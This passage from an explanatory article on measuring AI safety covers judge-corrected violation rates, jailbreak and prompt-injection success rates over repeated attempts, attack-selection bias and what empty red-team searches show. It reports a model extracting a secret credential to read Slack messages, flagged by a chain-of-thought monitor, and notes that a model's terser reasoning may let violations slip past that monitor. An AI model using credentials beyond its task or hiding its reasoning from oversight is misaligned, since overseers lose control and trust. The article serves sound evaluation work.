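Without the policy, Astra's category rates add up to 12.8%, nearly four times its overall rate of 3.4%. Overlap could account for some of the excess, since a model might leak data and make an unauthorised purchase in the same task. But overlap can't explain why the rate for unauthorised transactions alone is 6.8%, twice the overall rate. If both rates were shares of the same tasks, and every unauthorised transaction counted as a misaligned outcome, the overall rate would be at least 6.8%.

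OpenAI almost certainly divided each category's count by a smaller number of tasks, probably those in which that kind of outcome could happen. It doesn't state how it chose those tasks or how many there were, so a reader can't calculate the overall rate from the category rates.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 tasks, 400 involve purchases and the model makes a bad purchase in 20 of them, a rate of 5%. The other 600 involve private data and the model leaks some in 12, a rate of 2%. The two rates add up to 7%, but the model misbehaves in 32 of the 1,000 tasks, or 3.2%. The overall rate is the average of the category rates, weighted by each category's share of the tasks: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 2% = 3.2%.

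Rates can be added directly when they share a denominator and no case falls into two categories. In the Codex simulation, the monitor gave each final turn one severity level, and both of Astra's rates were shares of the same 54,218 tasks. So the 13.62% at severity 1 or 2 and the 0.063% at severity 3 or above add up to about 13.7%.

### From a test rate to a traffic rate

The same weighting can turn test results into an estimate for real traffic. A company divides its traffic into types of request, measures the violation rate on each type, and adds up the products:

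traffic rate = (share of type 1 × violation rate on type 1) + (share of type 2 × violation rate on type 2) + …

The shares must add up to 1. The simplest version has two types of request, harmful and harmless, and assumes the model never breaks the policy on a harmless one, so only the product for harmful requests is left. The table applies this to Fable 5.1's two violation rates, using two invented figures for the share of traffic that is harmful.

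| Share of requests that are harmful (invented) | Violations per million requests at 5.33% (API) | Violations per million requests at 0.47% (claude.ai) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 53 | about 5 |
| 1% | about 533 | about 47 |

A tenfold change in the share of requests that are harmful affects the number of violations per million requests about as much as the claude.ai system prompt does. An API service with few malicious users could therefore have roughly as many violations per million requests as a claude.ai-style service with ten times as many malicious users. A company that publishes only the 5.33% violation rate leaves out the share of requests that are harmful, which readers also need to estimate how much harm reaches the world.

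The assumption about harmless requests is risky because there are so many of them. If the model broke the policy on 0.01% of harmless requests, that would add about 100 violations per million, more than the 53 from harmful ones. For example, someone who asks for diet help with no bad intentions may still get an answer that encourages an eating disorder.

The calculation also assumes that the harmful requests in real traffic resemble those in the test. Anthropic's prompts cover 16 policy areas, and a service for schoolchildren would get a different mix from a service for programmers. Since most of the API gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from drug-related prompts, a service whose users rarely ask about drugs might see little difference between the two models. The correct weight for each policy area also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that violation rates typically varied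 more between weeks for one model than between models, although updates to the system prompt may have caused some of that variation.

Outside researchers can't see a company's traffic, so they need a substitute. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their chats released. Forecasts based on WildChat missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI conversations. That is a modest loss of accuracy for data two or three years old, and the forecasts still give a rough idea of which failures are common.

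A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, in which testers take more conversations from the kinds most likely to go wrong and then correct for this. The correction weights each kind's violation rate by its share of real traffic, so if risky conversations make up 1% of traffic and half of the sample, their rate still gets a weight of 0.01 in the total. This lets a hard test contribute to an estimate for real traffic, but only if the testers know how common its cases are. OpenAI's published scores on its Production Benchmarks don't come with such weights.

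### When the judge is wrong

Every rate so far is really the rate at which a judge flagged responses. Call the true violation rate a. The judge's true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of real violations that it flags. Its false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Real violations make up a share a of all responses, so correct flags make up TPR × a. Harmless responses make up the remaining 1 − a, so mistaken flags make up FPR × (1 − a). Together they give the observed rate:

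observed rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. It grades 10,000 responses, of which 50 are violations, a true rate of 0.5%. The judge flags 45 of the 50 violations and 199 of the 9,950 harmless responses. The observed rate is 244 in 10,000, or about 2.4%, which is almost five times the true rate, and fewer than one flag in five is correct. When violations are rare, a judge that sounds accurate can be badly misleading, because its small false positive rate applies to a very large number of harmless responses.

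Solving the equation for a gives a correction:

a = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. In the example, the estimator gives (2.44% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), which is 0.5%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge is better than random guessing, so that TPR is larger than FPR.

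In practice nobody knows TPR and FPR exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them on a calibration set with known correct labels and reporting a confidence interval with the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which estimates them from human labels, warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator, TPR − FPR, is close to zero.

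When violations are rare, a small error in the estimated FPR can badly distort the corrected violation rate, even with a good judge. If the testers in the example had estimated the FPR at 1.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be about 1.1%, twice the true rate. If they had estimated it at 2.5%, the corrected rate would be negative. To estimate an FPR of 2% to within 0.2 points, people would have to label about 19,000 harmless responses, and the corrected rate could still lie anywhere from about 0.3% to 0.7%. When flags are this rare, having people read all of them and discard the mistaken ones is often more practical, although this doesn't find the violations the judge missed.

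Such reading would be worthwhile for OpenAI's Codex simulation. Astra had 34 severe flags in 54,218 tasks. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000, it would produce about 27 false flags. OpenAI describes four of the flagged cases, including one in which Astra extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Those four look like real violations, but they don't show how many of the other 30 were.

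A judge that misses most violations causes the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checks for defects in agents that carry out transactions. The model caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns, and in one deployment it reported no defects. The correction doesn't help when the reported rate is zero, because multiplying zero still gives zero. The paper concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

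The paper also warns against putting its own figure of one in five straight into the formula, because the denominators must match inside the correction as well. That figure is a share of patterns, while the observed rate is a share of turns. One common pattern may account for hundreds of turns and a rare one for two, so a judge that catches a fifth of the patterns could catch most of the bad turns or almost none of them.

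Comparisons between models are safe from these errors only if the judge makes them at the same rates on each model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both truly fail in half of cases and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the observed failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its good responses, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. A company that calibrates its judge on one model and reuses the correction on the next assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on both.

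OpenAI's monitor may have missed more of Astra's violations than of Sol's. It judged misalignment from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before and between its actions, and OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter chains of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. Ignoring mistaken flags, the monitor would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra's violations as Sol's to account for the whole drop from 73 flags to 34. That is a large difference, so Astra probably did behave better than Sol on these tasks, but the true improvement may be smaller than 53%.

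## Jailbreak success rates and the number of attempts

Most violation rates are based on a model's first answer to each request. An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again, so a jailbreak success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker is allowed.

A jailbreak success rate is the share of goals that an attacker achieves, where a goal is one particular thing the attacker wants, such as a set of instructions that the policy forbids. Papers usually call this the attack success rate, or ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues consider that name misleading because it sounds like the share of attacks that succeed. If an attacker tries each of 10 goals 100 times and succeeds once on each, 1% of the attempts succeed but the jailbreak success rate is 100%.

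For some tests, Anthropic publishes two figures called "attack success rate", one calculated over all attempts and the other over scenarios. A scenario is a test task with a harmful outcome for the attacker to aim at. Only the scenario figure counts as a jailbreak success rate here.

Many of the figures reported with a number of attempts are for prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping that the agent will obey it. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same for both.

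Six conditions fix the meaning of a rate, and the 2026 system cards contain very different choices for each.

| Condition | Examples |
|---|---|
| Goals | 100 harmful queries; 40 coding scenarios |
| Attack method | A fixed list of known attacks; a program that adapts its attacks |
| Attempts allowed | 1, 10 or 15 per scenario; 200 per scenario |
| Feedback to the attacker | None; notice of each block, with the option of going back to an earlier point |
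| Safeguards present | The model alone; the model with its classifiers |
| Judge | A program that checks whether the harmful action took place; a language model that grades the answer |

The word "attempt" needs a definition. In OpenAI's tests with multi-turn attackers, one attempt can include several messages, because the attacker reads the model's answers and adjusts. Anthropic gives its in-house automated attacker up to 400 calls to the model, but a single line of attack can use many of them, so a limit of 400 calls is not the same as a limit of 400 attempts.

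### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two rates is meaningful if the two estimands are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate is a sound measurement of its estimand (measurement validity). Confidence intervals don't establish either condition, since they only account for sampling variation.

Their main example is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, a family of Meta models from 2023. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one called GCG. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses for each goal, from which a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge, while GCG got only one response per goal.

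The 0.89 therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often one response does. GCG builds its attack over 500 steps, and Huang and colleagues tested only the final version. They could have made the comparison fairer by testing 392 of the 500 versions and counting a goal as reached if any of them worked.

Unequal numbers of attempts can also make a sophisticated attack look better than it is. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 tries per goal, but they tried their baseline, the plain harmful request, only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain request 50 tries on a Llama 2 model, it succeeded on 83% of the goals. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point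 gap between the plain request and the best jailbreak means little.

Both of these examples fail the first condition. A comparison can also fail the second, for instance because the goals are badly chosen. Chu and colleagues' list of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the list's ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such a list doesn't show that a jailbreak works, because a well-behaved model would answer some of the requests anyway. As with violation rates, judge errors that differ between models or attack methods can also distort a comparison.

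### The formula for repeated attempts

The formula for violations in long conversations also works for repeated attempts. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of ten tries succeeds about 10% of the time, and at least one of 100 tries about 63% of the time. With 392 tries, all of them fail about 2% of the time (0.99³⁹²), so the attacker succeeds about 98% of the time. A method that works on only 1% of single tries can therefore have a nearly perfect success rate under the rules that Huang and colleagues used for their own method.

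If one company publishes a rate for one attempt and another publishes a rate for 100, a reader could try to compare them by using the formula to convert the first to a 100-attempt rate. This usually gives the wrong answer, because p differs from goal to goal.

Two hypothetical models are each tested on 100 jailbreak goals. Attempts on the first model always succeed for 20 of the goals and always fail for the other 80. On the second model, each attempt at any goal has an independent 20% chance of success. With one attempt per goal, both models have a success rate of about 20%. After 49 attempts per goal, the share of goals with at least one success is still 20% for the first model but almost 100% for the second.

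Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a real experiment. They gave Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests and collected 49 responses to each under many different settings, some of which made the answers more varied. The one-try success rate stayed at about 0.2 under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the answers became more varied. More variation gave a small chance of success to many requests that had practically none and lowered the chance for many others, so the average hardly changed. Over 49 tries, many of the requests with a small chance succeeded at least once.

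### What happened to Claude Opus 4.5

Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack AI models, and builds benchmarks from their attacks. In 2025 it tested Claude Opus 4.5 on one of these benchmarks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100.

If every goal had the same 4.7% chance of success on every attempt, the formula would predict about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The first prediction is a little too high, but the second is far above the actual 63%. A 63% success rate after 100 attempts implies a chance of about 1% per attempt, less than a quarter of the rate that Gray Swan measured on a single attempt.

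Goals of unequal difficulty would produce this pattern. The easy ones are reached in the first few attempts, and later attempts go mostly into goals that are hard or impossible. The expected share of goals reached after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all the goals, where p is each goal's own chance of being reached in a single attempt. That average is never higher than the result of putting the average p into the formula, because extra attempts add almost nothing on a goal that was already nearly certain to be reached.

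The table compares the reported rates with the equal-odds formula and with two invented mixtures of goals. In mixture A, 63% of the goals have a 7.5% chance of success per try and the rest have none. In mixture B, 61% have a 7.7% chance per try and the rest have a 0.05% chance.

| Attempts per goal | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Equal odds of 4.7% | Mixture A (invented) | Mixture B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
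| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.8% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| 1,000 | – | 100.0% | 63.0% | 76.3% |

Both mixtures match the reported rates to within about half a percentage point. But after 1,000 attempts, the success rate is still 63% in mixture A and has risen to 76% in mixture B. Three points on the curve aren't enough to tell whether a goal is impossible or takes 2,000 tries, so they don't reliably predict how often an attacker who makes more attempts would succeed.

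The formula can also fail because attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from refusals should have better odds on the fiftieth try than on the first, which would push the real rate above the formula's prediction. On Opus 4.5, however, unequal difficulty seems to have mattered more. Anthropic's system card for the model includes a test on coding tasks by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts its attacks. With extended thinking on, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% of the time when it had 200 attempts to refine its attack. Equal odds on every attempt would predict about 45% after 200 attempts.

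According to Anthropic's card, Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that thousands of expert red teamers had made on leading models, choosing ones that worked on several models besides the one they were written for. So the 4.7% is the success rate of proven attacks, and an ordinary attacker's first idea would probably succeed less often. The card charts hidden instructions alone and, separately, hidden instructions together with jailbreaks and direct attempts to override the model's instructions. Every success rate was higher in the combined chart. Anyone who quotes a rate from this benchmark should therefore state the set of attacks as well as the number of attempts.

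### Current results and their attempt limits

Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark of indirect prompt injections has 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, meaning tasks in which the model operates a screen as a person would. The attacks try to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or send money. Anthropic reports these rates for three of its models:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
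|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The equal-odds formula is more accurate here than it was for Opus 4.5. From Fable 5's single-attempt rate of 0.6%, it predicts 8.6% after 15 attempts, compared with the 6.5% reported. When rates are low and attempts are few, most goals remain unachieved after the last attempt, so differences in their difficulty have less effect on the result.

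The rates for Fable 5.1 depend on very few successes. Anthropic counted five successful attacks in 7,124 runs (0.07%), with about 193 runs for each of the 37 scenarios. If the five successes were in five different scenarios, a random 15 runs from one of those scenarios would include the success about 7.8% of the time. Averaging over all 37 scenarios gives 5/37 × 7.8%, or about 1.05%, very close to the published 1.0%. Treating the five successes as independent rare events gives a 95% range for the single-attempt rate of roughly 0.02% to 0.16%.

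OpenAI used a nearly identical set of Gray Swan attacks (1,810, compared with Anthropic's 1,804). Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With only one attempt per scenario, both rates would be lower, and the ratio between them could be different.

Comparing Astra's 8.5% with Fable 5.1's 1.0% is fairer than most such comparisons because the attacks nearly match and the attempt limit is the same, but the protections differ. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled. It tested Fable 5.1 with the classifiers that block biology and cyber misuse but without its special protections against prompt injection, and an older model answered in 23% of the runs. Fable 5.1 as a system probably resisted these attacks better than Astra. Even if its true rate were at the top of the range above, the attack success rate over 15 attempts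 would be only about 2.3%. The figures are from September 2026, and Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI also plots jailbreak results as curves over many attempt limits. Its multi-turn attackers try to get harmful help from the main model, tested without its production safeguards. If attackers get n attempts, the model counts as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This defender success rate is 100% minus the jailbreak success rate for n attempts, so it can only stay level or fall as n grows.

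A curve is more informative than a single rate because readers can choose the number of attempts that fits the threat they have in mind. Someone worried about casual misuse might look at the first few attempts, while someone worried about a determined group would look at the far end. If the curve is still falling at the largest number of attempts tested, more attempts would probably reach more goals. Two models' curves can also cross, in which case the model that is safer on the first attempt is less safe after many. OpenAI found that Astra improved on earlier models in this test. The attackers were quite different from the ones used in Astra's training, so the improvement isn't just the result of training against them.

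Some current results are reported without saying how many attempts were allowed. Gray Swan's Shade attacker tried to get useful information from Fable 5.1 in chat, and succeeded on none of 100 harmful queries and 2 of 100 dual-use ones. Anthropic doesn't state how many tries Shade had at each query. If it had five, the result would be weak evidence of what an attacker prepared to spend a week on one question could get. If it had 500, the result would be much more impressive. The two successes on dual-use queries are less worrying than they would have been on harmful ones.

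### A stronger attacker on the same test

The attack method can change a rate as much as the number of attempts does. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes a coding test that used two versions of Shade on 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on a wider range of attacks. The table shows results with the models' thinking turned on and without prompt injection probes, which check incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

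| Model | Older Shade: attempts | Older Shade: scenarios | Newer Shade: attempts | Newer Shade: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks much safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the newer one, even though the models and scenarios were the same. A success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and a low rate may only mean that the attacker was weak.

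A large attempt limit can also hide differences between models. The newer attacker succeeded in at least 36 of the 40 scenarios on every model, so the scenario rates are all 90% or higher, but its success rates for single attempts range from 19% to 91%. A limit of five or ten attempts might have separated the models better.

Two models can rank in opposite orders by attempt rate and by scenario rate. With the probes on, the newer Shade succeeded in 12.80% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 15.76% on Sonnet 5, but it succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and 35 on Sonnet 5. In a computer-use test with 14 scenarios, Shade had two successes in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario, and five successes on Opus 5, all in one scenario. These differences are small enough to be noise, and Anthropic treats the computer-use result that way, but the reversals show that the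 two rates measure different things.

Whether the attempt rate or the scenario rate matters more depends on the threat. If a criminal sends the same email to 1,000 people whose AI agents read their mail, each inbox gets one attempt, and the attempt rate is the better guide to the number of victims. If the criminal is after one company and can keep sending emails, the scenario rate is more relevant. Anthropic considers 200 attempts generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and repeated attempts make them easier to catch.

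Fable 5.1's coding results are harder to interpret because its cyber classifier redirects so many requests to Opus 4.8. In the test with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses, and 9.77% of the attacks that reached it succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the newer Shade, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, again with no successful attacks. The 56.87% therefore fairly describes the whole system in this test but is very misleading about Fable 5.1 alone. The classifier, which is meant to stop people from misusing the model for hacking, seems to have made the system easier to attack through hidden instructions.

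Results from different system cards are even harder to compare, because the attacker may have changed in between. Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 in computer use with extended thinking on, even with 200 attempts. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and said it would develop stronger attacks. For the next model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported a success rate in a graphical interface without safeguards of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, it was 0%. A stronger attacker, rather than a less safe model, could explain much of the increase from 0% to 78.6% in computer use.

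### Attacks chosen because they worked

Testers often build a fixed set of attacks by keeping the ones that succeeded against an existing model. This makes the existing model look worse than a new one, even if the two are equally robust. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks have the same bias.

For example, suppose testers write 1,000 attacks. The old model falls for 100 of them and the new model also falls for 100, but only 20 attacks beat both. On the full set, each model has a failure rate of 10%. The testers now keep only the 100 attacks that beat the old model. On this smaller set, the old model fails on 100% and the new model on 20%. If they had kept the attacks that beat the new model, the percentages would be the other way round. (All these numbers are invented, and they assume that a model responds to an attack in the same way every time.)

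OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts has this problem. Attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse fewer of them than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected. Some of Astra's lead over Sol on this set therefore comes from how the prompts were chosen. Its better results against the multi-turn attackers are stronger evidence, because those attackers respond to whichever model they face.

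Training can add to the newer model's advantage, because a model trained to resist a particular attacker will probably do well when tested against that attacker again. OpenAI dealt with this by taking half of the prompts in each fixed set from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. Astra therefore wasn't trained on attacks from that source, but the older models that the attackers had targeted are still at a disadvantage.

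OpenAI's two sets of results on indirect prompt injection show very different amounts of improvement. In its own automated test, the share of queries in which the model resisted the attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so failures became about 18 times rarer. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate over 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about three. The first test averages over single queries and the second allows 15 attempts, so the factors would differ even if the attacks were the same. OpenAI also trains its models with the automated red-teaming approach that its own test uses, which may explain some of the difference.

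Gray Swan's competitions create a similar bias. Participants write attacks against specific models, so those models usually do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that weren't in the competitions. Anthropic now reports results only for models that weren't targets. Dropping some older models also let it use more of the data, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. These changes make comparisons within the new card fairer, but a rate from an earlier card may be based on a different set of attacks.

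If Sol was a target in the competitions and Astra wasn't, some of the drop from 27.0% to 8.5% would come from how the attacks were selected. Selection is unlikely to explain all of it, because Astra also did better on OpenAI's other robustness tests. Gray Swan chose attacks that work on many models, which should reduce the bias somewhat, since attacks that exploit a quirk of one model are less likely to be chosen. That choice also raises the success rate for every model, so the absolute percentages are a poor estimate of how often a typical attack works.

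A fixed set of attacks can also make the newest models look safer than they would be against someone who targeted them. One of Anthropic's browser tests reused attacks from tests against the older Claude Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, these attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1, but an attacker who could practise on Fable 5.1 might do better. Anthropic warns that a model can do well on a fixed set of known attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones.

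### Where a violation rate becomes a jailbreak success rate

The violation rate and the jailbreak success rate are the same number if testers run each prompt on a fixed list of adversarial prompts once, and each prompt has its own goal. The share of prompts that lead to a violation is then also the share of goals reached in one attempt.

The violation rate and the jailbreak success rate can differ when several prompts share a goal. Suppose a list has 100 prompts, ten for each of ten goals, and ten of the prompts succeed. The violation rate is 10% however the successes are distributed. The jailbreak success rate, which counts a goal as achieved if any of its prompts succeeds, is 10% if all the successes belong to one goal and 100% if there is one success for each goal.

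A result is a violation rate if running another prompt adds a case to the denominator, and a jailbreak success rate if it gives the attacker another chance at a goal already in the denominator. OpenAI's results on its fixed jailbreak prompts are therefore violation rates, although OpenAI reports them as the share of attacks refused. Its results by attacker budget are jailbreak success rates, although it reports the defender's success rate instead of the attacker's.

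Anthropic's long conversations with simulated users are close to the boundary between jailbreak success rates and violation rates. The simulated user behaves much as an attacker would, and each conversation counts once. For a scenario about election fraud, one could reasonably call the result a jailbreak success rate with a limit of one conversation. In a conversation about suicide, the simulated user may represent someone in distress who isn't trying to defeat any safeguard. "Violation rate" is a better name for that result, because the failure would be just as serious if the user had never meant to cause it.

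## Red-team effort and what a search that finds nothing shows

Red-team effort is an input to testing, whereas a violation rate or a jailbreak success rate is an output. If Trajectory Labs had spent 148 hours attacking Fable 5.1 instead of about 74, readers would know more about the model, but it would be just as easy to break.

For the same reason, a lot of effort isn't a good score. A company with a very weak model could pay for 10,000 hours of red teaming and report that number in its system card. Effort matters most when a search finds little or nothing, because readers then need to know how hard people looked. "No universal jailbreak found" is a stronger statement after a month than after an afternoon, but how much stronger depends on who searched, what tools they had and what they were looking for.

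### Why the units don't convert

Testers report effort as expert hours, crowd hours, automated queries or compute, which cannot be converted into one another. For example, Anthropic and Gray Swan tested the cyber safeguards on Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, through a public bug bounty, a competition that pays people for the jailbreaks they find. By 5 June 2026, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak.

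Red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute took a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got a model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one.

These results don't show that one of the institute's hours is worth hundreds of crowd hours. Bounty participants had to get the model to complete a whole task, so a useful answer to one question wouldn't have counted as a success. They also had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The institute had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short time, and it warned that its time and effort were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards.

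The number of amateur hours that equals one expert hour also depends on the kind of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one jailbreak exploits a subtle gap in how a classifier reads long tasks. An expert has a 50% chance of finding it in 20 hours, and a crowd of amateurs has a 5% chance in 1,000 hours. Another jailbreak is an odd phrase that happens to get through. In the same hours, the expert has a 10% chance of finding it and the crowd has a 95% chance, because its members phrase things in so many different ways.

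A program can easily send thousands of queries that hardly differ. Compute measures the search even less directly than the number of queries does. A GPU-hour can be used to run the attacker, the target or the judge, or to train the attacker, and the number of queries it allows depends on the size of each model.

### The rule of three

Doctors have a similar problem when a complication hasn't yet occurred in any of their patients. If none of n patients had the complication, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave this rule in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons.

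The rule comes from asking how high the probability p could be before n tries without a single event would become surprising. All n tries miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Gray Swan's attacker got no useful answers to 100 harmful queries on Fable 5.1, so the attacker's true success rate on such queries could still be as high as about 3%.

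O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, lists three conditions for the calculation to be valid: independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Red teaming often doesn't meet the first and third. In a private competition on Fable 5, participants made 2,000 submissions without a successful jailbreak, which by the rule would put the success rate below 0.15% per submission. But suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people each submitted 100 variations on a single idea of their own. That would be closer to 20 independent tries than to 2,000, and the limit would be about 15%. The probability of success also changes if attackers learn as they go.

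The attempts must also resemble the attacks one is worried about. An outside partner of Anthropic tested Fable 5's launch safeguards with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn cyber requests. The UK AI Security Institute, testing the same safeguards, found its single-question jailbreak within hours. The partner's result was informative about attackers who copy published techniques, but it was a poor guide to what experts could do with new ones.

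Even with ideal sampling, an upper limit on the success rate per attempt isn't very reassuring about universal jailbreaks, because one person can find one and share it. If the 100,000 attempts in the public bounty had all been independent, the rule would put the chance of finding a universal jailbreak below 0.003% per attempt. At a rate just below that, which the empty search can't rule out, another 100,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of finding one.

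*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine probabilities. Suppose testers make 100 independent tries in each of ten policy areas and find nothing. The rule gives each area an upper limit of 3%, so the average of the ten limits is also 3%. But applying the rule to all 1,000 tries together gives a limit of 0.3% on the average rate.

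### How much an empty search should change one's mind

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the success rate of one kind of attempt, but a safety team usually wants to know whether its testers missed a jailbreak. To answer that, the team needs the detection probability, d, which is the chance that the search would have found a jailbreak of the stated kind if one existed. It also needs a prior, which is the probability it assigned before the search to such a jailbreak existing.

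Call the prior P. An empty search can happen in two ways. Either the jailbreak exists and the testers missed it, which has probability P × (1 − d), or there was nothing to find, which has probability 1 − P. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the jailbreak exists after all:

probability after the search = P(1 − d) ÷ [P(1 − d) + (1 − P)]

With a prior of 90% and a detection probability of 0.5, this is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 82%. With a detection probability of 0.9, it is 0.09 ÷ 0.19, or 47%. The table gives the result for other values.

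| Detection probability d | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% | Starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 8% | 50% |

Red-team hours can change the formula's result only by raising d, the probability of finding the jailbreak if it exists. Suppose the prior probability that it exists is 90% and the search finds nothing. A thousand hours spent on methods that could never have found it leave the probability at 90%, while 20 hours with a detection probability of 0.9 lower it to 47%.

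A second search that finds nothing adds evidence only if it could have found a flaw the first one missed. If two teams each have a 50% chance of finding an existing flaw and work independently, the chance that both miss it is 25%, so two empty searches lower a 90% prior probability that the flaw exists to 69%. If the second team tries exactly the same things as the first, the probability stays at 82%, where the first search left it. The teams' combined hours are the same in both cases.

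A high prior is reasonable for most AI systems. Computer Weekly reported that the UK AI Security Institute found every system it tested vulnerable to some sort of bypass. People will still disagree about the exact number, and no neutral choice can settle the disagreement. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that when an event has never occurred, different "noninformative" priors, meant to assume as little as possible, can lead to conflicting advice. It recommends using all the available information and being "candid" rather than "conservative". Red-team testers could be candid by publishing an estimate of d and letting readers supply their own prior.

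How much a search that finds nothing shows also depends on the claim being tested. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. On that view, the prior probability that some universal jailbreak exists is close to 100%, and no realistic search will lower it much. It is more useful to ask whether, for example, three skilled people could find one within a month. The prior probability of that is lower, and having three skilled people search for a month is much more likely to settle it.

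Anthropic gives no detection probability for any of the searches of Fable 5. Testers can estimate one, for example by planting known weaknesses and counting how many the searchers find.

### Diminishing returns

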